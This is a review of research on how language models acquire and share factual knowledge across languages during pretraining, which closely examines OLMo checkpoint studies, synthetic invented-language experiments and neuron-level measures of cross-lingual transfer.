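*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* follows OLMo 7B, whose developers released both its checkpoints and its training text, a mostly English collection called Dolma. Liu and colleagues tested the model every 1,000 steps up to step 50,000, then every 5,000 steps up to step 400,000, when it had been trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens. They used 1,197 KLAR facts from 12 relations, in 12 languages and seven scripts. Each prompt began with three solved examples, and an answer counted as correct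 if the output contained the full object.

English accuracy reached about 80% by step 50,000 (about 209 billion tokens) and hardly rose after that. Arabic, Japanese and Korean levelled off far earlier, typically before step 2,000, and at much lower accuracy. Catalan, French and Spanish kept improving. Script predicted the shape of a language's accuracy curve better than language family did. Greek is related to English but levelled off early, while Turkish, which is unrelated but uses the Latin alphabet, kept improving.

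The published counts for step 400,000 give an accuracy of 82% in English, 60% in French, 53% in Spanish, 40% in Catalan, 31% in Russian and 18% in Arabic. (These figures leave out facts whose subject and object have the same spelling in two of the languages.)

### Why consistency with English follows accuracy

In every language, consistency with English rose and levelled off almost exactly as accuracy did. If the model knows in English nearly every fact that it knows in Catalan, the number right in both languages is close to its Catalan total, and the number right in at least one is close to its English total:

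consistency(Catalan, English) ≈ accuracy(Catalan) ÷ accuracy(English)

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly in English at two checkpoints. In Catalan it answers 200 correctly at the first and 400 at the second, all of which it also answers correctly in English. Consistency doubles from 200 ÷ 800 = 0.25 to 400 ÷ 800 = 0.50, only because the model answers more questions correctly in Catalan.

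Consistency would rise even if the model learned the two languages separately. If the facts it knew in Catalan were a random sample of the 1,000, it would know 80% of them in English too. Consistency would then rise from 160 ÷ 840 (0.19) to 320 ÷ 880 (0.36). A rising curve therefore isn't evidence that knowledge passes from English to Catalan. Liu and colleagues stress the gap that remains between English and most other languages and take it as a sign that a barrier to transfer persists throughout pretraining.

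The curve is very different for RankC, a measure that ignores correctness and compares how a model ranks the candidate answers in two languages. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained models with about 1 billion parameters on English and one other language. They tested checkpoints on PolyFact, the set of parallel facts that von Rad and colleagues had built for their study of reinforcement learning. Accuracy improved substantially over 30 billion tokens of training, but RankC for English with German or French had already reached 0.75 to 0.80 after 2 billion tokens and barely moved afterwards. For English with Arabic or Chinese, RankC rose by only 0.04 to 0.07.

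The rankings agree before most of the gain in accuracy, so shared knowledge probably explains little of this early agreement. Spelling may explain some of it. Many names look the same in English, German and French, so a model that simply ranks familiar names higher would produce similar rankings in all three languages.

### Do models learn the facts they see most often?

To find out which facts OLMo learns, Liu and colleagues counted the documents in Dolma that contain both a fact's subject and its object. For the Chinese version of (France, capital, Paris), these are the documents with both 法国 and 巴黎. A document can mention both without stating the fact, so the count is an approximation, though a common one in this field.

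They then pooled all 12 languages and compared the log of this frequency with the probability that the model recalled a fact. The relationship was weak at steps 5,000 and 10,000. By step 30,000 (about 125 billion tokens) the correlation was 0.95, and at step 400,000 it was 0.93.

These high correlations are calculated across groups of facts. If the model recalls 20% of the facts in a rare group, 40% in a middle group and 60% in a common group, the three points can lie on a perfect line even though frequency doesn't explain many of the individual answers. Pooling the languages also raises the correlation, because English facts are more common in Dolma than Arabic ones and the model recalls them more often.

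The upward trend also appears within each language, but sometimes it depends on very few facts. Russian recall was almost perfect for facts in more than 1,000 documents. But of the 1,084 Russian facts that remain after shared names are removed, only 21 appear in at least 201 documents.

Frequency alone also does not determine when models learn or forget a fact, according to *LMEnt* (2025), which tracks facts through pretraining and finds that the timing varies by relation. In the models it covers, fact acquisition was highest in the last interval of training, whereas OLMo's English accuracy had nearly stopped rising after an eighth of the steps. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) reports that OLMo 7B learns English facts about locations faster, and retains them more stably, than facts whose answers are names.

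### Which correct answers count as surprising?

Liu and colleagues next asked whether frequency could predict individual answers at step 400,000. For each language they chose a threshold t and applied a simple rule:

predict "correct" if the fact appears in at least t documents, otherwise predict "wrong"

They set t at the value that gave the most correct predictions. The model still answers some facts below this threshold correctly, contrary to prediction, and they attribute most of these cases to transfer from English. In Greek, for instance, the threshold was 483 documents, so a correct answer about a fact that appears in only 40 Greek documents counts as a case of likely transfer.

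The rule was right for 60% to 84% of the facts, depending on the language, and Liu and colleagues call frequency a strong predictor for many languages. The published counts allow the rule to be compared with a simpler method that predicts "correct" for every fact in English, French and Spanish and "wrong" for every fact in the other languages. The table again leaves out facts with shared names.

| Language | Threshold (documents) | Correct answers | Correct answers below the threshold | Threshold rule right | Same prediction for every fact right |
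|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 747 of 914 | 7 | 82.2% | 81.7% |
| French | 19 | 570 of 943 | 134 | 62.4% | 60.4% |
| Spanish | 5 | 497 of 933 | 106 | 58.5% | 53.3% |
| Catalan | 2,506 | 384 of 950 | 359 | 60.4% | 59.6% |
| Turkish | 3,068 | 396 of 1,057 | 369 | 63.6% | 62.5% |
| Russian | 201 | 336 of 1,084 | 319 | 70.2% | 69.0% |
| Chinese | 502 | 313 of 1,192 | 296 | 74.6% | 73.7% |
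| Japanese | 352 | 220 of 1,193 | 212 | 81.8% | 81.6% |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 210 of 1,197 | 209 | 82.5% | 82.5% |

Knowing the frequency improves the predictions by more than about two percentage points only in Spanish. In Arabic, it corrects the prediction for a single fact. The predictions score high in Arabic and Japanese mostly because the model is often wrong in those languages.

The thresholds also classify some fairly frequent facts as "rare". An Arabic fact that appears in 3,000 documents counts as rare, while an English fact counts as common once it appears in 108. As a result, 209 of the 210 correct Arabic answers count as surprising, so any description of the surprising answers describes nearly all the correct ones. Many of these facts probably are rare, because most facts in the non-Latin scripts appear in few or no Dolma documents, but the threshold doesn't separate them from the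 more frequent ones.

Liu and colleagues tested the rule by choosing new thresholds on 5,000 random samples, each containing 90% of the facts. The Arabic threshold ranged from 953 to 3,485, but the rule's accuracy stayed almost the same. They interpret this as evidence that the rule is robust, but accuracy would also be stable if the threshold hardly affected it.

### Transfer from English, or guessing?

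The surprising answers cluster in a few relations, notably continent and religion in most languages. Instruments and manufacturers are also prominent in languages with non-Latin scripts. Latin-script languages have surprising answers in a wider range of relations, including citizenship. Liu and colleagues suggest that named entities transfer easily between languages, especially when their spellings are similar, as with "Bulgària" in Catalan and "Bulgaristan" in Turkish.

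Guessing would produce much the same clusters. A model that picked one of seven continents at random would get about 30 of the 212 continent questions right, a seventh of all the correct answers in Arabic. A model that used the sound of a name as a clue would do better. Birthplaces are also named entities, but questions about them have far more possible answers, and Arabic accuracy on them was close to zero.

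The timing of improvement in Arabic also fits guessing better than transfer. Arabic accuracy levelled off around step 2,000, after about 8 billion tokens, and at step 10,000 frequency was still only weakly related to recall across the 12 languages. If Arabic answers depended on facts the model had learned from English, they should have kept improving while it was learning those facts.

Liu and colleagues see early transfer in the learning curves of the surprising answers. In Arabic, Greek and Korean, the model could answer more than 60% of these questions by step 20,000. But they selected only questions that the model answers correctly at step 400,000, so every curve has to end at 100%. In Arabic, where the selection includes almost every correct answer, the curve adds little information to the accuracy curve.

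It does suggest that the set of facts the model answered correctly changed somewhat during training. If total Arabic accuracy was already near its final level at step 20,000, the model later gave wrong answers for up to 40% of the facts it had right at that step. Guesses that changed between checkpoints could explain this, but so could a model learning facts and then forgetting them.

The evidence for transfer is stronger in languages that kept improving. Answers about rare facts accumulated gradually in Spanish, Russian and Chinese, perhaps because Dolma contains more text in those languages. The Ukrainian curve stayed close to the Russian one, and in the finished model the two languages agreed more with each other than with languages in other scripts. Liu and colleagues therefore suspect that some Ukrainian answers come from Russian rather than English.

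Most facts in the table are common in English, whether or not the model can answer them in another language. Only 18 of the 914 English facts appear in fewer than 108 documents. A common English counterpart therefore cannot explain why the model succeeds on one rare Arabic fact and fails on another.

Spelling can also distort the counts. A search for one Arabic spelling of a name can miss documents that use another, so a fact may look rarer than it is. A French search for "France" and "Paris" also finds English documents, so a fact may look more common than it is. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis without the name pairs that are identical in two of their languages, and on average more than 98% of the surprising answers stayed the same. But this check cannot detect transfer through shared spellings. If OLMo learned a French fact entirely from English pages with the same two names, the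 fact would count as frequent, so its correct answer would not count as surprising.

### Do the hidden states support the idea of transfer?

For more direct evidence, Liu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states at the final token of each prompt and of its English version, averaged across all layers. They excluded facts whose object is spelled the same in English. At first, rare facts that the model would answer correctly by the end of pretraining were about as similar to their English versions as rare facts that it would get wrong. After about 50,000 steps, the correct ones were clearly more similar in nearly every language. Ukrainian was an exception, with little difference between the two groups.

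The two groups differ in their mix of relations as well as in transfer. The correct group contains many questions about continents and religions, and the wrong group must contain more questions about birthplaces and other relations that the model seldom gets right. Some question templates may resemble their English versions more closely than others. Comparing the groups within one relation would remove that difference.

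A correct answer can also cause the similarity. When the model is about to produce "Asia" in both Arabic and English, its two final states lead to answers with the same meaning, so they may well be more alike than the states before two different answers. The order of events in Arabic, Greek and Korean fits this reading, since most of the correct answers were in place by step 20,000, well before the clear separation in similarity. The facts that the model kept getting wrong also became more similar to their English versions, so alignment was not enough to produce a correct answer.

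High similarity is weaker evidence of shared meaning than it seems, because hidden states in these models tend to point in similar directions whatever the text. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) measured this in 21 models from five families, not including OLMo. At the layers where languages mixed most, two randomly chosen hidden states had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 to 0.99. If OLMo's hidden states came to point in similar directions during training, similarity would rise for every group of facts without any gain in shared meaning. This problem affects the gap between the two groups at one checkpoint less than it affects the rise over time.

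Averaging over layers also hides the stage at which the groups differ. In a model with 32 layers, the average rises by 0.01 whether the advantage is 0.32 in a single layer, which could come from conversion alone, or 0.01 in every layer.

### Deleting a fact from one language

*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) objects that the OLMo study only observes training, and so cannot show that English text causes correct answers in other languages. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) changed the training text in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained only on English text and code, and continued its pretraining on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. In some versions they first deleted sentences about 500 test facts. They included a small proportion of English text in the new training so that the model would not forget what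 it knew.

The model chose the object of each fact from five candidates. In the hard test, the wrong candidates were close to the right one, such as a country's largest non-capital city instead of its capital. In the easy test, they were random objects from the same relation. The table gives percent accuracy in Persian.

| Persian text in training | Hard test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 31.4 |
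| Full text | 46.6 | 61.6 |
| Without sentences that contain both subject and object | 40.0 | 54.2 |
| Without any sentence that contains the subject | 32.4 | 42.4 |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2 | 61.4 |

Persian training raised accuracy on the hard test by 20.6 points. When the model had never seen the subject's name in Persian, the gain was 6.4 points, just under a third of that. Transfer from English explains at most 6.4 points in that version, because general practice in Persian may also have helped.

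Some transfer did take place. Without training on any Persian sentences about the subjects, the model correctly answered in Persian 39.9% of the questions it answered correctly in English, compared with 24.4% of those it didn't. Before the Persian training, the two figures were 27.5% and 24.1%, so differences in difficulty cannot explain most of the gap. Transfer also depended on how often a subject appeared in the English text. Persian accuracy was close to the baseline for subjects with fewer than 1,000 appearances, and 46% to 51% for those with between 100,000 and 10 million.

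In the third row of the table, deleting every sentence that contained both the subject and the object lowered the score by only 6.6 points. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model pieced facts together from neighbouring sentences. Counting whole documents, as Liu and colleagues did in the OLMo study, would catch many of those cases, but it would still miss facts that use a different spelling. Oji and colleagues had to search for five Persian forms of the word "physics" alone.

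The easy test shows how much guesswork can resemble transfer. On facts about Persian subjects that the model knew in English, it scored 55.2% when the wrong candidates were random and 25.0% when they were similar to the right answer. A Persian name is enough to rule out most foreign cities, but not to choose between two cities in Iran. OLMo had to write its answers without a list of candidates, but similar clues could still help it guess continents, religions and citizenship.

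Controlled training with invented facts suggests that transfer across scripts is inefficient. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, a mention of a fact in the other language counted about 0.9% as much as a mention in the language of the question for a small English–Arabic model. This result may understate transfer in larger models or between languages that share a script, such as French and English.

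### Which layers change during training?

Several later studies examine both layers and training checkpoints, though most use tasks other than factual recall. They suggest that languages begin to share representations early in pretraining, while the ability to write in a particular language takes longer to develop.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) finds that sharing across languages was still incomplete in BLOOM after 6 billion tokens. At that point the model had separate features for grammatical roles in individual languages, such as one that detects the main verb in English. Many of these features merged into cross-lingual ones later in training. The checkpoint at 55 billion tokens also contained more abstract features, including one for the concept of a boss.

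Holmström and colleagues report a sudden change in BLOOM with 1.1 billion parameters. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, the share of tokens whose hidden states fit the typical states of another language better than those of their own jumped from 0.13 to 0.79. This number should be interpreted with caution, because they also show that high values arise when the calculation keeps only two dimensions, which have lost most information about language. But a second measure, based on the languages of each state's nearest neighbours in the full space, jumped at the same steps.

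The 560-million-parameter BLOOM, which Wang and colleagues used to locate conversion errors, never made this jump. On the neighbour measure, where 1 means complete mixing, it peaked at 0.25, compared with 0.40 for the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM. The smaller model's errors may therefore reflect an incomplete shared space as well as a faulty last step.

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) ran a causal test on 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM 1.7B. Like Dumas and colleagues, they averaged a noun's hidden states over dozens of language pairs and inserted the average into a prompt to translate a different noun. For most language pairs, the model then produced the inserted noun in the right language at least as often as it translated that noun normally. This held from early in training. The first checkpoint came after about 48 billion of 4 trillion tokens.

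The output language mattered more than the input language. Patching improved accuracy most when the model had to write English, less for Chinese and least for Russian. Since the inserted state already held the concept, much of this difference must come from how well the model turns a shared concept into a Russian word. Starting the patch anywhere from layer 6 to layer 14 gave almost the same pattern over training. The method generally stopped working by layer 16, so the experiment cannot show how the last layers developed.

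Körner and colleagues repeated part of the test on OLMo-2 7B, a successor to the model in the frequency study. Patching also worked in OLMo-2, but less well than in EuroLLM, and it improved more gradually. Hidden states from a task that only copies English words worked better than the cross-lingual average, especially early in pretraining. They suggest that OLMo-2 aligns languages later because its training text is almost all English.

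Their manual checks showed that the accuracy curves can rise without the model getting better at translating. For example, patching changed the translation of the French word "avocat" from "avocado" to "attorney". Both meanings are correct, but the answer key expected "attorney". At early checkpoints, the model often copied the input word instead of translating it. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) also describes copying before translation, based on 200 snapshots of a model trained on nine languages. Factual questions can make copying hard to detect, because copying "Paris" from English into French gives a correct answer.

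Two studies of models' internal language also point to changes near the output. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact* (2026) compares checkpoints from several model families, including OLMo, and finds most of the changes in the late layers. Its two methods for identifying the internal language often disagree, so its evidence about where the changes occur is more reliable than its evidence about which language the models use. *OpenSeal* (2026) applies the logit lens to a Chinese gap-filling task while two 7-billion-parameter models continue their pretraining. Chinese words replaced English ones earlier and more abruptly in the model trained on multilingual text than in the model trained only on translated pairs. The multilingual-text model also assigned lower probabilities to English, especially in layers 30 and 31.

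If factual recall develops in the same way, OLMo's slow gains in Spanish could come from getting better at converting facts it could already recall in English by step 50,000. However, better recognition of Spanish names would produce the same accuracy curve. Liu and colleagues studied entity alignment and inferred that models learn to match names across languages more easily than they learn to answer consistently. But they inferred this from fully trained models, including an OLMo family that was weak at both tasks.

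Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu come closest to tracking factual recall over pretraining. They measured how often a sentence's nearest match in the other language was its translation, at each layer and checkpoint of their 16-layer models. This alignment generally rose during training. It rose most clearly between English and Arabic and between English and Chinese, although factual rankings in those pairs hardly became more consistent. They also used the logit lens to measure factual accuracy at each layer, but only at the end of training, after 30 billion tokens. The correct answer became readable at an earlier layer in models whose tokenizers gave the second language a larger share of the vocabulary.

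## What makes a model build shared or separate representations during training?

A model trained on English and Chinese text can store the capital of Canada once, in a form it can retrieve from a question in either language, or store it separately for each language. With separate storage, the two languages have no common retrieval stage, and learning about Ottawa from English text doesn't help the model answer a question in Chinese. Training rewards the model for predicting the next token, and both arrangements can do that equally well on text the model has already seen, so training doesn't directly favour either one.

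To find out what makes a model build shared or separate representations, *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (Google DeepMind) trained very small models on invented facts in invented languages. This setup allowed control over which facts appeared in which language.

### Facts in two invented languages

The team made up thousands of facts about people's births and deaths, using 100 cities, 20 birth years and 30 death years. Each "language" is a set of sentence templates filled with random tokens, usually five templates for each type of fact. A woman's birthplace reads "Aaliyah Anderson hat Aust meet V from Wh Sheffield" in one language and "1922 cel 117 Aaliyah Anderson top Barcel Sheffield" in the other. The two languages' templates share no tokens, but people, cities and years are spelled the same in both.

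The team varies the share of facts that appear in every template of both languages from 0% to 30%, while keeping the total amount of training text the same. Each remaining fact appears in only one language, and the team holds back at least one of that language's templates from training. The held-back templates test recall in the training language, and the other language's templates test transfer.

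Most of the models had six layers and about 2 million parameters. They recalled more than 99% of the facts in the training language, but between 40% and 100% in the other language. One model transferred years perfectly but not cities, although it recalled both perfectly in the training language.

The names and answers are identical in the two languages, so these errors cannot come from an unfamiliar script or a failed translation. In many templates the person's name also comes first, so a left-to-right model computes the same hidden state for it in either language. In those templates, the model fails to retrieve the fact because it doesn't connect the second language's wording with what it learned through the first.

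### When the languages separate

To find out when representations split by language, the team compared hidden states at the token just before the answer in two models. Both models learned the same facts, but 8% of the facts were parallel in one and 30% in the other. Around checkpoint 564, the first model's hidden states for a sentence became more similar to those for other sentences in the same language than to those for sentences with the same meaning. This is very early in training, since some of the team's other comparisons use checkpoint 40,000. The split was most visible in the lowest layers. The second model avoided this phase and eventually transferred every fact.

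The team's language unification score measures how far a model avoids this split. If X is the set of hidden states for one fact in one language and Y the set for the same fact in the other, the score is

unification = average over facts of [sim(X, Y) ÷ sim(X, X)]

where sim is the average cosine similarity. Suppose different wordings of a fact have a similarity of 0.9 within a language and 0.45 across languages. The score is then 0.5, while a model that ignores the language would score about 1. An untrained model also scores about 1, because it doesn't yet distinguish languages or facts. To choose between checkpoints, the team therefore multiplies the score by accuracy in the language of training.

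Across training runs, the score correlated with accuracy in the other language at 0.97. A version based on gradients, which show how each example would change the model's weights, reached 0.94. These correlations are high partly because the runs differ in their share of parallel facts, which also predicts transfer well, so the score may add less than they suggest. In a further test with 110 runs, which also differed in their share of parallel facts, choosing a model by its score worked as well as choosing it with a small cross-lingual test set.

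### Two properties of the text

The team proposes that a model separates languages if it learns to tell them apart before it learns the facts. Two properties of the training text make this more likely.

One factor is how informative the language is about the answer. Suppose 80% of the births in Spanish text are in Madrid and 20% in Athens, with the reverse in Greek text, and the two languages have equally many births. Without any information about the person, a model can guess the city correctly 80% of the time if it uses the language, but only half the time if it ignores it. The language supplies about 0.28 of the 1 bit needed to identify the city. If both cities were equally common in both languages, it would supply nothing.

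The team tested this by adding the same new facts to a dataset in two ways. One version evened out how often each city and year appeared in the two languages, and the other exaggerated the existing differences. Transfer was better with the balanced version, even when no fact appeared in both languages. The team suggests that parallel facts help partly because they make the answers' frequencies more alike in the two languages.

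The other property, which the team calls extractability, is how easily the model can detect the language. A single letter can distinguish Greek from English, while Spanish and Italian can look alike for several words. In the default setup, any template word identifies the language. Splitting the text into characters and writing everything in lower case made detection harder and improved transfer. Writing one language in capitals made detection easier again and worsened transfer, although the tokenizer and the facts were the same.

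Adding templates to vary the wording also improved transfer substantially in a setting where no single token identified the language, while ten times as many facts or ten times as much training did not.

### Do pretrained models follow the same pattern?

The team did not calculate the unification score for any pretrained language model. They tested a consequence of their account: languages with more tokens in common should be harder to tell apart, and models should answer more consistently in them. For Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B, they measured the overlap between English and each other language as

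overlap = (tokens used in both languages) ÷ (tokens used in either language)

The correlation between token overlap and consistency with English averaged 0.69 across the models and ranged from 0.43 to 0.85. Shared spellings of names could also produce this correlation, without any change in how the model stores facts. In a breakdown by source language, overlap explained 69% of the variation in accuracy for German and Spanish but almost none for Japanese or Chinese, perhaps because they share few tokens with most other languages.

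Model size had little effect in the synthetic experiments, even with ten times the usual number of parameters, but the larger models still had only about 20 million. Real languages also have different names for the same things, unlike the invented languages in these experiments.

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* removes that simplification in models with 360 million and 7 billion parameters. The researchers scattered 2,048 invented facts through ordinary training text, such as what a fictional company sells. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or about 1,000 times in each language. They then fitted the line

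accuracy in A = α + β(A) · mentions in A + β(B) · mentions in B

and took β(B) ÷ β(A) as the value of a mention in the other language. If 100 mentions in English raise English accuracy by 20 points and 100 mentions in Arabic raise it by 1, an Arabic mention is worth 5% of an English one. By this measure, the 0.9% of the small English–Arabic model rose to only 5.9% in the larger one, averaged over both directions.

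One study trained models on two copies of English to separate the effect of tokens from that of grammar and culture. The copies differ only in the number assigned to each token, so the model has no direct sign that they are the same language. In some versions, part of each token's embedding, the vector that first represents it in the model, was tied to the embedding of its counterpart in the other copy.

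| Relation between the two copies of English | Value of a mention in the other copy |
|---|---|
| Separate tokens, 360 million parameters | −2.6% |
| Separate tokens, 7 billion parameters | −1.5% |
| Separate tokens, both copies of the same text | −0.1% |
| 20% of each embedding tied | 8.6% |
| 50% of each embedding tied | 82.7% |
| Embeddings identical at first, then free to change | 78.6% |

The slightly negative values are noise around zero. The models with separate tokens learned two sets of embeddings with similar structure but didn't match each word with its counterpart in the other set.

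The third row seems to conflict with the account in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, because two copies of the same text mention every city equally often. But the answers also have different tokens in each copy, so a model must distinguish the copies to produce any answer. In that sense, the language is highly informative. English and Chinese differ in the same way, since the same answer is "Ottawa" in English and 渥太华 in Chinese.

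The results of the copied-language experiment may also depend more on how the model handles names than on how it stores facts. If the model reads about an invented company in only one copy of the language, nothing links the company's name to the tokens that spell it in the other. The model could then fail at subject resolution, before it can use a shared fact. The researchers repeated their main experiments with common human names, but a model that hasn't matched the tokens of the two copies can't match familiar names either.

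For real languages, replacing each Arabic word with an English counterpart while keeping Arabic word order and grammar raised the value of a mention in the 360-million-parameter model from 0.9% to 12.6%. The equivalent change to Russian raised it from 1.9% to 23.3%. Shuffling the Arabic dictionary so that the words no longer matched in meaning reduced the value to 3.0%, and spelling Arabic in Latin letters left it at about zero. Shared tokens therefore help when they have the same meaning in both languages. Even then, a mention in the other language was worth less than a quarter of a native one.

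Making a name familiar in the second language may not help by itself. In one version of their experiment, Oji and colleagues gave the English model Persian text in which they had replaced every sentence about the test subjects with neutral sentences that included the names but no facts about them. On the hard test, the model's Persian accuracy was 28.0%, compared with 32.4% when the names never appeared. They suggest that the model may have built a shallow, Persian-only representation of each subject, though the repetitive sentences could also have harmed it.

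### Shared neurons in natural training runs

The first studies of multilingual checkpoints followed grammar and sentence meaning instead of facts. Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models*, retrained XLM-R and saved 39 checkpoints over 1.5 million steps. They trained simple classifiers on its hidden states, for instance to identify which words in a sentence are grammatically linked. On that task, accuracy in every language was within 2% of its best by pretraining step 20,000. When they trained the classifier on one language and tested it on another, accuracy took an average of 115,000 pretraining steps to come within 2% of its best.

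The useful information moved to lower layers as training went on, and the last layer often got worse. A study of only the output could therefore miss shared representations that develop in lower layers.

*Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (Wang, Minervini and Ponti, 2024) examines whether languages come to use the same neurons. At several checkpoints of BLOOM, the researchers identified the 50 components of the hidden state that best revealed a grammatical feature, such as singular or plural, in each language. Checkpoints where these components overlapped more between languages were better at transferring a task learned in English. In the two smaller models, the correlations between average overlap and average transfer ranged from 0.80 to 0.94.

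But each of those models has a checkpoint at which the overlap nearly vanishes and performance collapses even in English, and one such point can produce a high correlation by itself. The largest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, has no such drop. Its correlations were 0.40 and 0.26, but they were based on only four checkpoints and were not statistically significant. Comparisons of individual language pairs still gave values above 0.5.

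A later paper, *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2025), studied concepts rather than grammar. For each of 200 concepts, such as an earthquake, it identified the MLP neurons in BLOOM that best distinguish sentences about that concept from other sentences, separately in each of many languages. In the 560-million-parameter model, the overlap between languages was low at training step 1,000. It grew, mostly in layers 10 to 17 of 24, until any two languages shared about a sixth of their top 500 neurons.

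The researchers also used Spanish text to identify neurons for a concept, then activated those neurons and let the model generate text freely. At training step 10,000, it wrote mainly in Spanish. At step 400,000, it still wrote about the concept, but mostly in English. The neurons apparently no longer determined the language, so the model defaulted to its most common one. Neurons identified with Swahili text never led the model to write in Swahili, so a model may share a concept across languages without being able to express it in all of them.

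Language-specific parts can remain even as overlap grows. *Converging to a Lingua Franca* (2024), another study of BLOOM checkpoints, describes a common space for meaning alongside neurons dedicated to particular languages. Switching off one language's neurons badly damaged the model's ability in that language, but it kept its ability in others. In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) found that the number of language-specific neurons fell early, then rose for most of training. Their four English–Finnish models, each with 1.4 billion parameters, still developed well-aligned middle layers.

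Translated sentence pairs made up between none and 5% of the training text of those four models. The pairs may have sped up alignment at first but made almost no difference to its final level. This result can be consistent with the strong effect of parallel facts in the synthetic experiments, because ordinary English and Finnish articles state many of the same facts without being translations of each other. A model trained without translated pairs can therefore still learn from parallel facts.

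The findings on timing are harder to reconcile. Some models trained on invented languages separated them early and later transferred poorly between them, whereas BLOOM's representations of different languages started out separate and converged during training. This may be partly because the studies measure different things. The concept of an earthquake appears often in BLOOM's training data, in many languages, which gives the model many chances to merge the versions. A minor writer's birthplace may appear only a few times, in one language. In the synthetic models trained on unbalanced text, the influence of language on the hidden states also peaked early and then shrank, though it stayed larger than in the models trained on balanced text.

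Matching patterns across languages are also weaker evidence of shared storage than they seem. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares models that each learned a single language, so they cannot share storage. Yet a fixed rotation could convert an English model's hidden state into one that another language's model could use. In a test on capitals, the rotated state moved the prediction to the intended city in 85% of cases, compared with 98% for a state from the same language and about 50% for a random one. Two separate stores of facts can therefore have nearly the same geometry, even within one model.

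### What separate storage means for the three stages

Disabling neurons is a more direct test of storage. The table shows what to expect for the capital of Canada in three simple cases.

| How the model stores the fact | Chinese question | Effect of better conversion | Effect on Chinese of disabling the neurons behind the English answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, for both languages | Right, unless another stage fails | Helps if the model loses the object late | Harmful |
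| For English only | Wrong, except by a lucky guess | None | None |
| Once for each language | Right, unless another stage fails | Helps if the model loses the object late | None |

In the second case, Ottawa never reaches the final token position when the question is in Chinese, so the model has nothing to convert. It might then rely on the most common associations with Canadian cities in Chinese text, which could be one source of answers like "Toronto". In the third case, the two answers agree even though the model stores the fact separately for each language, so consistent answers are not evidence of shared storage.

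For *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad and colleagues ran such a test on their bilingual models. They took facts that a model answered correctly in both languages, with different words for the answer, and found the 100 MLP neurons that contributed most in each language. They then measured how much the answer in language t suffered when they disabled its own neurons, d(own), or the other language's, d(cross). Disabling neurons for an unrelated fact gave the baselines b:

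transfer rate = [d(cross) − b(cross)] ÷ [d(own) − b(own)]

If disabling a fact's own neurons causes a 10-point drop, disabling the other language's neurons causes a 7-point drop, and both baselines are 4 points, the rate is (7 − 4) ÷ (10 − 4), or 0.5. A rate of 1 would mean that the other language's neurons matter as much as the fact's own, and a rate of 0 would mean that they matter no more than neurons for an unrelated fact.

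With a tokenizer built for 419 languages, the rate of fact sharing with English was 0.51 for German, 0.34 for French and 0.10 for Arabic. With tokenizers built for only the two languages in each pair, the rates rose to 0.61, 0.56 and 0.33, while Chinese showed little systematic change. The models therefore shared facts only in part, and least across scripts, but sharing generally increased when the tokenizer gave the second language more of the vocabulary. This larger vocabulary share had almost no effect on how much training on one language improved the prediction of ordinary text in the other.

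The test covers only facts that the model gets right in both languages, so it cannot show how often separate storage causes wrong answers. In one fifth of the model errors that Lu and colleagues studied, the correct English answer ranked highest in the middle layers. Separate storage is unlikely to explain these errors, because the model had retrieved knowledge that it could express in English. It is one of several possible explanations for the other four fifths.

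Repairs that act before retrieval can still give a model access to a fact it stored only for English. For example, putting the English name into a Japanese question may direct the model to what it learned from English text. Such a repair does not create a shared representation of the fact. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* adds that making answers agree after pretraining cannot recover the capacity a model has already used to store the same fact twice.
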